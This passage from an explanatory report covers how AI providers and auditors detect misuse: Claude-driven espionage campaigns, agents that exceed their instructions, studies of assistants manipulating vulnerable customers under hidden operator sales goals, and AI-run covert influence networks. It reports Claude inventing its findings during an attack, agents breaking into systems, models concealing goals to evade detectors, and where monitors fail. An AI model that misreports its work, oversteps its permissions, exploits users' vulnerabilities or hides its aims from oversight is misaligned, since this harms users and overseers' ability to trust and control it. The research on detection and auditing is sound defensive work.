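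The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords or deciding which data to take.

Anthropic explains the detection only briefly, saying that the sustained nature of the group's attack eventually triggered it. The report also describes thousands of requests at peak times, at several operations per second, and large amounts of incoming data compared with the text Claude wrote. Anthropic presents these patterns as evidence that Claude was working largely by itself, so it is unclear whether they also triggered the detection.

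During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the group went undetected, which is the most important missing figure for judging the monitoring.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The group GTG-1002 scored 100, but a count of attack techniques would not have made it stand out. It used 30 techniques, and although the median account used 16, several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group was unusual because its system carried out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human involvement. Anthropic is now developing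 ways to detect that pattern.

A better warning sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised computer to reach others. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This does not show that misuse as a whole became more dangerous, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

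The public could confirm very little about GTG-1002. Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, which the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Anthropic published none. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared them privately with organisations it has information-sharing agreements with. Those organisations may have been able to check parts of the account.

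The evidence for China's involvement was also largely private, and Klein said he couldn't disclose everything. He cited the group's similarities to earlier Chinese operations and its choice of targets, which would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but working hours are weak evidence because anyone can imitate them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones. She suggested they might have wanted publicity.

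Other critics questioned how autonomous the attack was. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. The article also casts doubt on the value of the automation, since so few attacks succeeded. Anthropic reports that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had intervened.

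Klein's description supports part of this criticism. He told CyberScoop that building the system was the hardest part and that people did it, so the 80–90% figure, which is Anthropic's estimate, describes only the work done once the system existed. He still estimated that the same attacks would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The objections cast more doubt on the 80–90% figure than on whether Anthropic found and stopped an attack.

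### Newer cases

Anthropic's 2026 report answers some of the criticism by publishing indicators of compromise for many of its cases. Outside evidence also partly supports one case, in which a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or military drones. The group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests, and Microsoft described the same method in July 2026. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group.

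GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to change and rebuild it. This could weaken a standard defence, in which one company shares the signature of a malicious file so that others can block it.

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. Its AI agents kept looking for software flaws and collecting information while their owners were away, and one part of the operation identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

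Stolen accounts were a recurring problem. A French-speaking hacktivist used other customers' API keys, the passwords software uses to connect to a model, in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. A provider checking only account details would have seen a legitimate customer.

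Some weapons developers were equally hard to identify from their accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a swarm of armed drones, but eight had done only ordinary freelance work. The ninth was part of a project whose software could select human targets and order a detonation without anyone's approval.

A banned user also keeps whatever the model has already produced. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so the group could still use it after losing its accounts.

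### Agents that exceed their instructions

In all these cases, a person wanted the harmful result, but an agent can also cause harm while working for an honest user, for example by deleting files it was only meant to read. Knowing the customer's identity does not help detect such harm, so a monitor has to compare each action with what the user asked for and what the operator allowed.

Fixed rules can catch the clearest violations. If an agent may read a customer database but not change it, the software can reject every command that would make a change. Whether other actions are violations depends on context. Sending an email may be part of the task or a way to leak data, so a second model needs to read the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed message. Yang's measurements, described earlier, support combining rules with an AI judge, since the two tended to miss different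 actions.

The monitor has to act before a harmful step takes effect, because blocking the account afterwards won't restore a deleted database. Checking every step slows the agent down, so an operator might check only actions that are hard to reverse, but this could miss a series of small actions that are harmful together. Monitors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do and why.

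When a developer uses agents internally, outsiders depend on its willingness to disclose failures, as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Legitimate work that looks dangerous

Security professionals write attack code to test their clients' systems, and biologists study how viruses evade immunity to develop vaccines. A stricter classifier would stop more attackers but also more of these people.

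Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off in biology. The grant application on relatives of smallpox focused on weakening a virus by removing one of its genes, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Anthropic's classifier did not block it. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that might lead to painkillers or to weapons. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons capable of mass casualties.

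Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. An institution's name is therefore a poor reason to block someone, but it can justify closer review.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It already takes a similar approach in cybersecurity. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, while defenders can apply to a verification programme for work that could also help attackers. This would reduce false alarms among verified professionals, but it makes identity checks more important. People have already evaded ordinary checks by using resellers and stolen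 keys.

### What one provider cannot see

An attacker can split work between AI providers as well as between accounts. The chikungunya platform sent some requests to Claude and others to competitors' models, so each provider saw only part of the activity. A Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences used Claude alongside a model on a private network that no outside provider could monitor. Outside providers also cannot monitor people who run open-weight models themselves.

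Providers reduce this problem by warning each other. Anthropic says it shares findings with other AI companies when an operation uses their models, and passes technical indicators to partners in government and industry. But a warning usually comes after one company has investigated, and by then the recipients may no longer have the relevant conversations. Sharing raw data earlier would make it easier to link an operation's activity across companies, but would spread innocent customers' information among competitors.

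Zero data retention creates a similar gap within a single provider. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later review a conversation that seemed harmless at the time. Anthropic therefore considers some data retention necessary for the safe use of its most capable models in biology.

### Privacy and its cost in detection

People give AI models medical details, trade secrets and private messages. Monitoring exposes some of this to the provider's staff, and most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. At the error rates in the earlier single-detector example, reviewers would read about a thousand innocent conversations for each harmful one.

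Providers can learn about general patterns of use without having staff read individual conversations. One approach works like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a short description of each group.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions and totals.

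This can reveal a new type of fraud or a large network of accounts that send similar requests, but it is much worse at finding individuals. If the system discards groups with fewer than 50 accounts, a campaign like the one with 15,000 accounts could remain visible, but a lone poisoner would be removed in the last step. A summary can also repeat a user's misleading explanation. The chikungunya platform's developers described their code as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals, and a summary might have included that description.

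The provider has to go back to the original conversations before it can ban anyone. It could require a specific reason and a second person's approval before staff open them, and keep a record of who read what. These rules would limit snooping but slow down urgent investigations. Letting staff read only what a classifier has flagged protects more people's privacy, but then nobody finds the cases the classifier missed.

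Deleting conversations after a fixed period limits the damage from a leak or later misuse of the data. With a 30-day limit, such as the one AWS applies to Claude Fable, investigators could reconstruct most of the hacktivist's month-long campaign if they noticed it as it ended. If they noticed it two weeks later, about half of the record would be gone. Keeping only flagged conversations for longer would preserve some evidence while better protecting everyone else's privacy, but it would not help if every request in an attack looked harmless.

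## Detecting manipulation in conversations

A conversation alone seldom proves manipulation, so an auditor has to compare what an assistant said with what it would otherwise have said.

### What an auditor has to show

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around people's reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can examine. It distinguishes process harm, the wrong of treating someone this way, from outcome harm, which follows only if the person changes a belief or acts against their own interests.

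To use this definition in an audit, an inspector needs evidence of three things:

- **Steering:** the assistant pushes people towards an option that it would not otherwise recommend.
- **Exploitation or concealment:** it uses a person's weakness as a lever, or hides a fact or goal that matters to the decision.
- **Responsibility:** the push comes from the operator's instructions, the developer's training or some other identifiable cause.

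Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban applies only if all of its conditions are met.

| What the auditor shows | Closest condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The system materially distorts behaviour, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Comparison with an assistant that has no sales goal; trials with people |
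| Exploitation or concealment | It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair an informed decision | The conversation, checked against the facts |
| Responsibility | Somebody put the system on the market, put it into service or used it | System prompt, contracts, training records |
| Harm | The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Purchases, refunds, medical outcomes |

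The ban applies if distortion is either the objective or the effect, so an auditor does not have to prove that anyone intended it. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and this ban also applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

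Harm is the hardest condition to test, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured small changes in belief and behaviour. Experiments like theirs can show that an assistant steers people, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the result is serious enough for the ban to apply.

### A test with hidden sales goals

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., November 2026) reports the largest test of this kind discussed here. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When its system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

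Their method, Goal-Anchored Probing (GAP), has five steps:

1. Ask a model 20 times which of two options a customer should take, without giving it a sales goal. Keep the scenario only if at least 12 answers are clear and at least 80% of those agree.
2. Make the option that the model did not recommend the operator's goal, and put this goal in the system prompt.
3. Write pairs of customer messages that differ in one sentence. One customer writes "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the matched control writes that money is not an issue.
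4. Collect two replies to each message, both with and without the goal.
5. Label whether each reply pushes the goal, and whether it exploits the customer's disclosure by using it as a reason or as pressure.

The researchers tested 15 models on 540 scenarios involving everyday decisions in areas such as health, finance, housing and travel. Each customer disclosed distress, financial strain, a lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask. Each system prompt contained either no goal, a plain goal, a goal that the assistant had to hide, a goal described as company policy, or a goal with a reward of 100 points for success. Four disclosures in two versions each, five system prompts and two replies per combination make 80 replies per model for each scenario. Of the 8,100 pairs of model and scenario, 7,745 passed the first step, which gave 619,600 replies.

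To find out whether a goal makes an assistant target vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues calculate a difference-in-differences:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Here *e* is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a lever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant uses money worries this way in 4% of replies without a goal and 22% with one. With customers who say that money is not an issue, it uses that fact as a lever in 3% of replies without a goal and 11% with one, for instance by telling them that they can easily afford the upgrade. Then

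$$\tau = (22 - 4) - (11 - 3) = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Subtracting the rates measured when the model has no goal removes what it does anyway. Subtracting the increase among control customers removes the effect of selling harder to everyone. The remaining 10 points measure how much more the model exploits customers who are short of money.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal. The nine open-weight models pushed the option that goal favored in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and in 54.1% when they had a plain one. Three Gemini models did so in 86.5–91.4% of replies with a plain goal. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which did so in at most 2.1% of replies under any prompt.

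Twelve models used distress or financial strain as a lever. The table shows *τ* in percentage points for the open-weight models.

| Customer's disclosure | Plain goal | Goal with a reward | Goal to be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +11.6 | +0.4 |
| Financial strain | +10.4 | +15.8 | +10.2 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −8.4 | −0.7 |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

Telling the assistant to hide its goal almost eliminated these models' extra exploitation of distressed customers but barely reduced their extra exploitation of customers short of money. Distress had the largest effect when the operator wanted to sell something costlier or faster (14.5 points), while financial strain had the largest effect when the operator wanted the customer to skip a protective step (12.7 points). In one such reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite encouraged a waiter who was short of money to stop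 a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four.

Some models did the opposite. GPT-5.4-mini pushed plain goals in 31.3% of replies, but the effect of a customer's financial strain was −6.7 points. When told to sell a $120 seat selection to a customer with little money, it advised the customer not to buy. Developers can apparently make models less willing to exploit customers, although the study doesn't establish what OpenAI changed.

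The figures show that a single sentence in a system prompt is often enough to produce manipulation. They don't measure how often real shopping assistants manipulate people, because the customers and companies were fictional, each conversation was a single exchange in English with exactly two options, and the goal always contradicted the model's own advice.

### Recognising exploitation in a reply

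An outside auditor may have the conversation but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to distinguish replies that pushed a goal by exploiting the customer's disclosure from replies that pushed it in other ways. They trained these detectors on replies from the open-weight models with a plain goal, then tested them on new scenarios, all four kinds of goal prompt, and six closed models. Half of the test cases were exploitative, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

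The best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers prompted them, because the two other language models that created the labels received more detailed instructions and scored each sentence separately.

The same reply can be exploitative in one conversation and harmless in another, depending on the customer's message. The researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and found 4,226 cases in which this changed the label. On these cases, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance. A detector they trained on such pairs, using both the message and the reply, was right 96% of the time.

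The detectors were weakest where exploitation was most common. When customers said they were short of money, the best detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes by open-weight models and 30% of those by closed models. For matched customers without money worries, it missed 10% for open-weight models and 3% for closed models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that exploitative replies are harder to detect when customers mention money troubles because sympathetic replies mention those troubles too, often in the same words.

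The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on. When the researchers left one of the four disclosures out of the training data and tested the detectors on it, the AUROC was 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four. A detector trained on anxiety and debt might therefore do poorly with customers who mention a bereavement.

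The base-rate problem also applies. In a more realistic mix, 9.1% of replies were exploitative. One detector caught 67% of them, and 65% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If only one reply in 1,000 were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The detector would still be useful for choosing which services to investigate, but a single alarm would be weak evidence that the reply was exploitative.

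### Finding out who set the goal

Models sometimes push an option without being told to, so an exploitative reply does not prove that the operator wanted it. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish pushes caused by an operator's goal from those that appeared without one. The detectors achieved an AUROC of 95% on open-weight models with a plain goal.

The detectors' accuracy fell to 61% when the system prompt told open-weight models to hide the goal, and to 53% when it told closed models to do so. Guessing would get 50%. Two human annotators did little better, correctly judging 56% and 66% of 50 such cases. The detectors scored 88% when the assistant concealed the goal by imitating a caring friend, but 48% when it gave only plain facts in a neutral tone.

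Training on all four kinds of goal prompt, with the same total number of replies, raised the score for hidden goals in closed models from 53% to 84%. Most of the improvement depended on training examples with hidden goals. Without them, the score for open-weight models was only 59.5%. Training on examples of other ways to hide a goal raised the score to 82% on a style that was not in the training data. An operator could still invent a style that the auditor had not anticipated.

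Exploitation remained detectable when the goal was hidden, with an AUROC of about 90%. An auditor may therefore have good evidence that customers are being exploited but almost none about who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals. This would help with honest operators, but a dishonest one could omit the relevant goal. An investigator would therefore still need the system prompt and proof that it was the one in use. Methods that look for signs of deception inside the model need even deeper access.

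### Whether manipulation changes what people do

All these measurements concern what an assistant says. To study whether it succeeds in manipulating people, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The tests involved decisions about public policy, investments and food supplements.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Two groups had conversations of at least five exchanges with versions of the model that secretly promoted one side. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The other was given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. The third group read cards that favoured one side. All participants rated their views or preferences before and after, and could then act on them, for example by signing a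 petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

In conversations about public policy, the version told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both versions changed more participants' beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs in more people, but it was not significantly better at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest bonus money. In the supplement task, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards did.

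Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These correlations within conversations don't prove that the tactics caused the difference, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results for participants in India differed significantly from results for those in Britain or the United States, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

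Comparing the chatbot with the card group also makes the cause harder to identify, because talking to any chatbot, even an honest one, may be more persuasive than reading cards. To measure the effect of the operator's goal, an auditor needs a comparison with the same chatbot without that goal.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the experiment. The computer randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and an uninfluenced reader would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

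| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

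The accuracy figures count participants who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but the chatbot still influenced many more choices than the search page did. The warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiment, the chatbot strongly steered participants' choices but did little material harm. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, so most of those who had kept it still wanted it. The result might be different for a worse product or a more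 expensive decision. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden goal made the odds of choosing an inferior option five to eight times as high, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested whether changes in a person's beliefs can be estimated from the transcript of a conversation. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal in some conversations and a beneficial one or none in others. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

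The researchers then scored the transcripts using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. Readers could be unmoved by a transcript full of manipulative tactics, or change their minds after reading one in which the detectors recognised none.

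Asking language models directly to predict the change worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. The best prediction still had a typical error of 20 points, while predicting the average change for everybody would have given an error of about 22 points, so using the conversation barely improved predictions for individuals. A transcript can therefore be evidence of how an assistant behaved, but it is a poor measure of the harm the assistant did.

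### Warning people during the conversation

A warning tool on the user's side could protect people from manipulation without the operator's cooperation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the tool marked manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the goal behind it. Participants' beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 3.3 points out of 100 with the tool and 15.3 points without it.

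This is a large effect, but the tool took its labels from a source no real tool would have: the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded each tactic before using it. When Smith and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the tactics from the text, its answers hardly agreed with human annotators' answers. Also, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same warnings would make people reject honest advice.

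*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested a real detector, an open-weight model that reads each turn of a conversation and warns the user, with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Immediate warnings reduced this to 53.7%. When users also had to write a response, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

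The warnings helped even though they did not lead participants to report more manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies. This and the low detection rates in the book experiment suggest that a regulator who waits for complaints will miss most manipulation, and that a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a service is honest.

### Is it just salesmanship?

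A critic might say that "manipulation" is just a name for sales talk the auditor dislikes. Shop assistants have always had sales targets, and good ones adapt their pitch to the customer.

A detector that defined manipulation broadly enough to include all persuasion would flag almost every reply from a language model. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for 40 persuasive techniques in simulated everyday conversations with five models. Of the 7,657 model replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique, even though nobody had told the models to persuade. The most common was an appeal to logic. Of the popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit, 63.4% contained a persuasive technique.

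One way to test the objection is to ask whether people who read the same reply independently reach the same verdict. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is how often two people agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of replies but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

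| What two people judged | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply pushes a known goal | Jiang and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Whether it uses the customer's disclosure as a lever | Jiang and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Which persuasive techniques it contains | Poungpeth and colleagues | 0.60 averaged over techniques, 0.85 over all judgements |
| Which manipulative tactics and hidden incentives it contains | Smith and colleagues | 0.35–0.49 |

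The studies used different replies and categories, so small differences between them mean little. Still, people agreed much more on whether a sentence exploited a particular disclosure than on which manipulative tactics and incentives a reply contained. This supports the critic on broad labels but not on narrow ones. Even the figure of 0.69 may overstate agreement, because two-thirds of the replies in that test came from sets limited to cases on which two AI judges had already agreed. Over all replies, the AI judges' agreement on exploitation was 0.60 on a similar scale.

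The matched comparison answers much of the remaining objection. A salesperson who praises the voucher equally to everyone scores zero on *τ*, however enthusiastic the pitch. A positive score means the goal leads the assistant to use a customer's difficulty against them more often than it uses the opposite circumstance.

A positive score can include behaviour that some people would call good service. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a hidden goal of selling a $3,000 laser treatment package, offered monthly payments to a customer short of money. The AI judges labelled this exploitation, but another customer might welcome the offer. Manipulation that affects everyone equally can also score zero. A false claim about stock made to every customer cancels out in the subtraction, so the auditor also has to check factual claims.

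### A protocol for auditing a live service

These studies suggest a way to test an assistant from outside:

1. **Choose decisions with measurable stakes.** One option should cost more, offer less protection or carry a greater risk, and the auditor should be able to check the assistant's factual claims about it.
2. **Record the neutral recommendation.** The auditor runs the same model without the operator's instructions, at least 20 times for each decision, and keeps the decisions on which it gives a consistent answer.
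3. **Create similar test accounts.** They should have the same apparent age, location and purchase history. Each conversation needs a fresh account if the assistant remembers customers.
4. **Send matched messages.** Half of the accounts, chosen at random, disclose a difficulty, and the others state the opposite. The wording should vary between pairs, and scripted follow-up questions should test whether pressure builds over several turns.
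5. **Send the same messages to the model without the operator's instructions.** This supplies the two no-goal rates in the formula.
6. **Judge the replies blind.** Reviewers who don't know which replies came from the live service decide whether each one pushes an option, uses the disclosure as a lever or contains a false statement.
7. **Measure the harm.** The auditor combines the cost of the worse option with evidence of how many more customers choose it.

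Comparing the service with the uninstructed model is the hardest step for an outside auditor, who must know which model the service uses and be able to run it with similar settings. Without this comparison, the auditor can still show that the service treats vulnerable customers differently, but the cause may be the model itself. Even with it, the difference could come from additional training or documents the operator connected to the assistant. The auditor would then have good grounds for demanding the system prompt and those other materials.

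The auditor also needs enough replies. If replies are independent and the rates match those in the invented example above, 100 replies in each of the four groups would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, too large to establish an effect of 10. With 500 in each group, or 2,000 in total, the margin would be about 5 points. The auditor should spread the replies over many decisions, because asking one question 500 times would give a precise answer about that question only.

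Test accounts can't show how many real customers were harmed, because no real customer is making the decisions. For that, the auditor needs the operator's sales records or a trial with informed volunteers. Suppose 20,000 customers a year tell the airline's assistant that money is tight, and a trial shows that its sales goal makes an extra 10% of them, or 2,000 people, choose the $150 voucher over the $420 refund. Each loses at least $270, for a total of at least $540,000 a year. Lawyers might still dispute whether losing $270 is significant harm to someone who can't pay the rent.

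Other cases would not need such a calculation. In Jiang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a goal of keeping a customer with a head injury away from the emergency department. The customer felt unwell and said they were too anxious to think straight. The assistant used that anxiety as a reason to stay at home and sleep it off.

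## Detecting covert influence campaigns

Some manipulation cannot be detected from any single message. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts criticising American data centres. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. The posts misled readers about who was writing them and how many people agreed. A moderator who saw only one post would have had little reason to remove it, because many real Americans worry about how data centres affect their electricity bills.

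A covert influence campaign uses coordinated messages or accounts that hide who is behind them. To find one, an investigator has to examine the network of accounts instead of judging posts one at a time.

### Linking the accounts

A typical search for a network has four steps:

1. Collect posts and record the traces each account leaves, such as links, hashtags, images, wording and posting times.
2. Connect two accounts whenever they share a trace, and give rare traces more weight. Thousands of strangers may link to the same newspaper, but few will link to the same obscure website.
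3. Keep only the connections that are stronger than chance would explain.
4. Look for tightly connected groups and investigate them by hand.

The third step is hard because even a very accurate test produces many false links when it compares every pair of accounts. Suppose two unrelated people each post ten times a day, at random moments over 16 waking hours. In a month, about six of the first person's 300 posts will fall within a minute of one of the second person's. Sixty such coincidences would be very hard to explain by chance. But 100,000 accounts make about five billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would still produce about 5,000 false links.

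*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtags also make many real people act alike online, usually because they share an emotion or an identity. Football fans, for example, post at the same time when their team scores. Coordination is therefore a reason to investigate, but the investigator still has to establish that someone is hiding something.

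*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests of bot detectors give inflated results because they compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post far less. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on data from a later election or a different platform than the training data.

### When every account writes its own text

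Older campaigns often copied and pasted the same text across accounts. Most detection methods look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or closely matched timing, according to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study that simulates discussions on the messaging service Telegram. Language models remove much of this overlap with no extra effort, since they can give each account its own paraphrase or translation.

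Influence campaigns can vary more than the text of their posts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that coordinated accounts now adjust the intervals between their posts and imitate the language of genuine communities. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes how this could develop, with groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in different tones, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

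Comparing the meaning of posts instead of their wording recovers some of the lost signal, but genuine supporters of a cause also repeat its arguments. A simultaneous change of argument is a more telling sign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) lists such changes among the signs worth studying, along with a division of tasks between accounts and movement between platforms. If 50 accounts that have complained about prices for weeks all switch to a border dispute on the same morning, and nothing in the news explains it, the timing reveals the connection even if the wording of their posts differs.

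Account histories can also help, though a patient operator can build up innocuous ones in advance. Before Taiwan's local elections in November 2026, researchers at Vanderbilt University and the Taiwanese non-profit Doublethink Lab found suspicious accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually introducing messages favouring unification with China. According to Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections*, some had spent months publishing AI-generated pictures on Instagram before posting about politics on another platform, Threads. Some posted during business hours, which suggested that people were running them. Because ordinary users may also start posting about politics shortly before an election, the evidence is that many accounts make the same shift.

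Platforms can see shared infrastructure, such as internet addresses, devices and phone numbers, which outsiders mostly can't. Varying the text of posts doesn't affect this signal, but using proxies does. In August 2026, Meta removed 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts whose Iranian operators posed as Americans. All their traffic went through proxies and hosting services in the United States and Canada, according to the Greek outlet Proto Thema's *Η Meta «ξήλωσε» ιρανικό δίκτυο προπαγάνδας που χρησιμοποιούσε AI*. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* reports that the network had more than 79,000 followers on Instagram.

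The AI provider may have the most direct evidence, because it can see one customer writing for several supposedly unrelated people. In a campaign that OpenAI linked to the pro-Kremlin network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets that appeared on six X accounts. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that OpenAI found exact matches between ChatGPT's answers and the published comments. Posts received between 57 and more than 150,000 views, and the accounts had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers, so reach probably depended more on the account than on the text.

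| Signal | Who can see it | What different text does to it | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, links and hashtags | Anyone | Removes copied text; links remain if the campaign promotes a website | Activists and fans copy each other too |
| Repeated themes | Anyone | Hides them from searches for matching words, less so from comparisons of meaning | Genuine supporters share the same themes |
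| Timing | Anyone | Nothing, but the same software can vary the timing | News events make strangers post together |
| Account histories | Anyone, until the account disappears | Little | Operators can prepare accounts months ahead |
| Shared infrastructure | The platform | Nothing | Proxies; innocent people who share a network |
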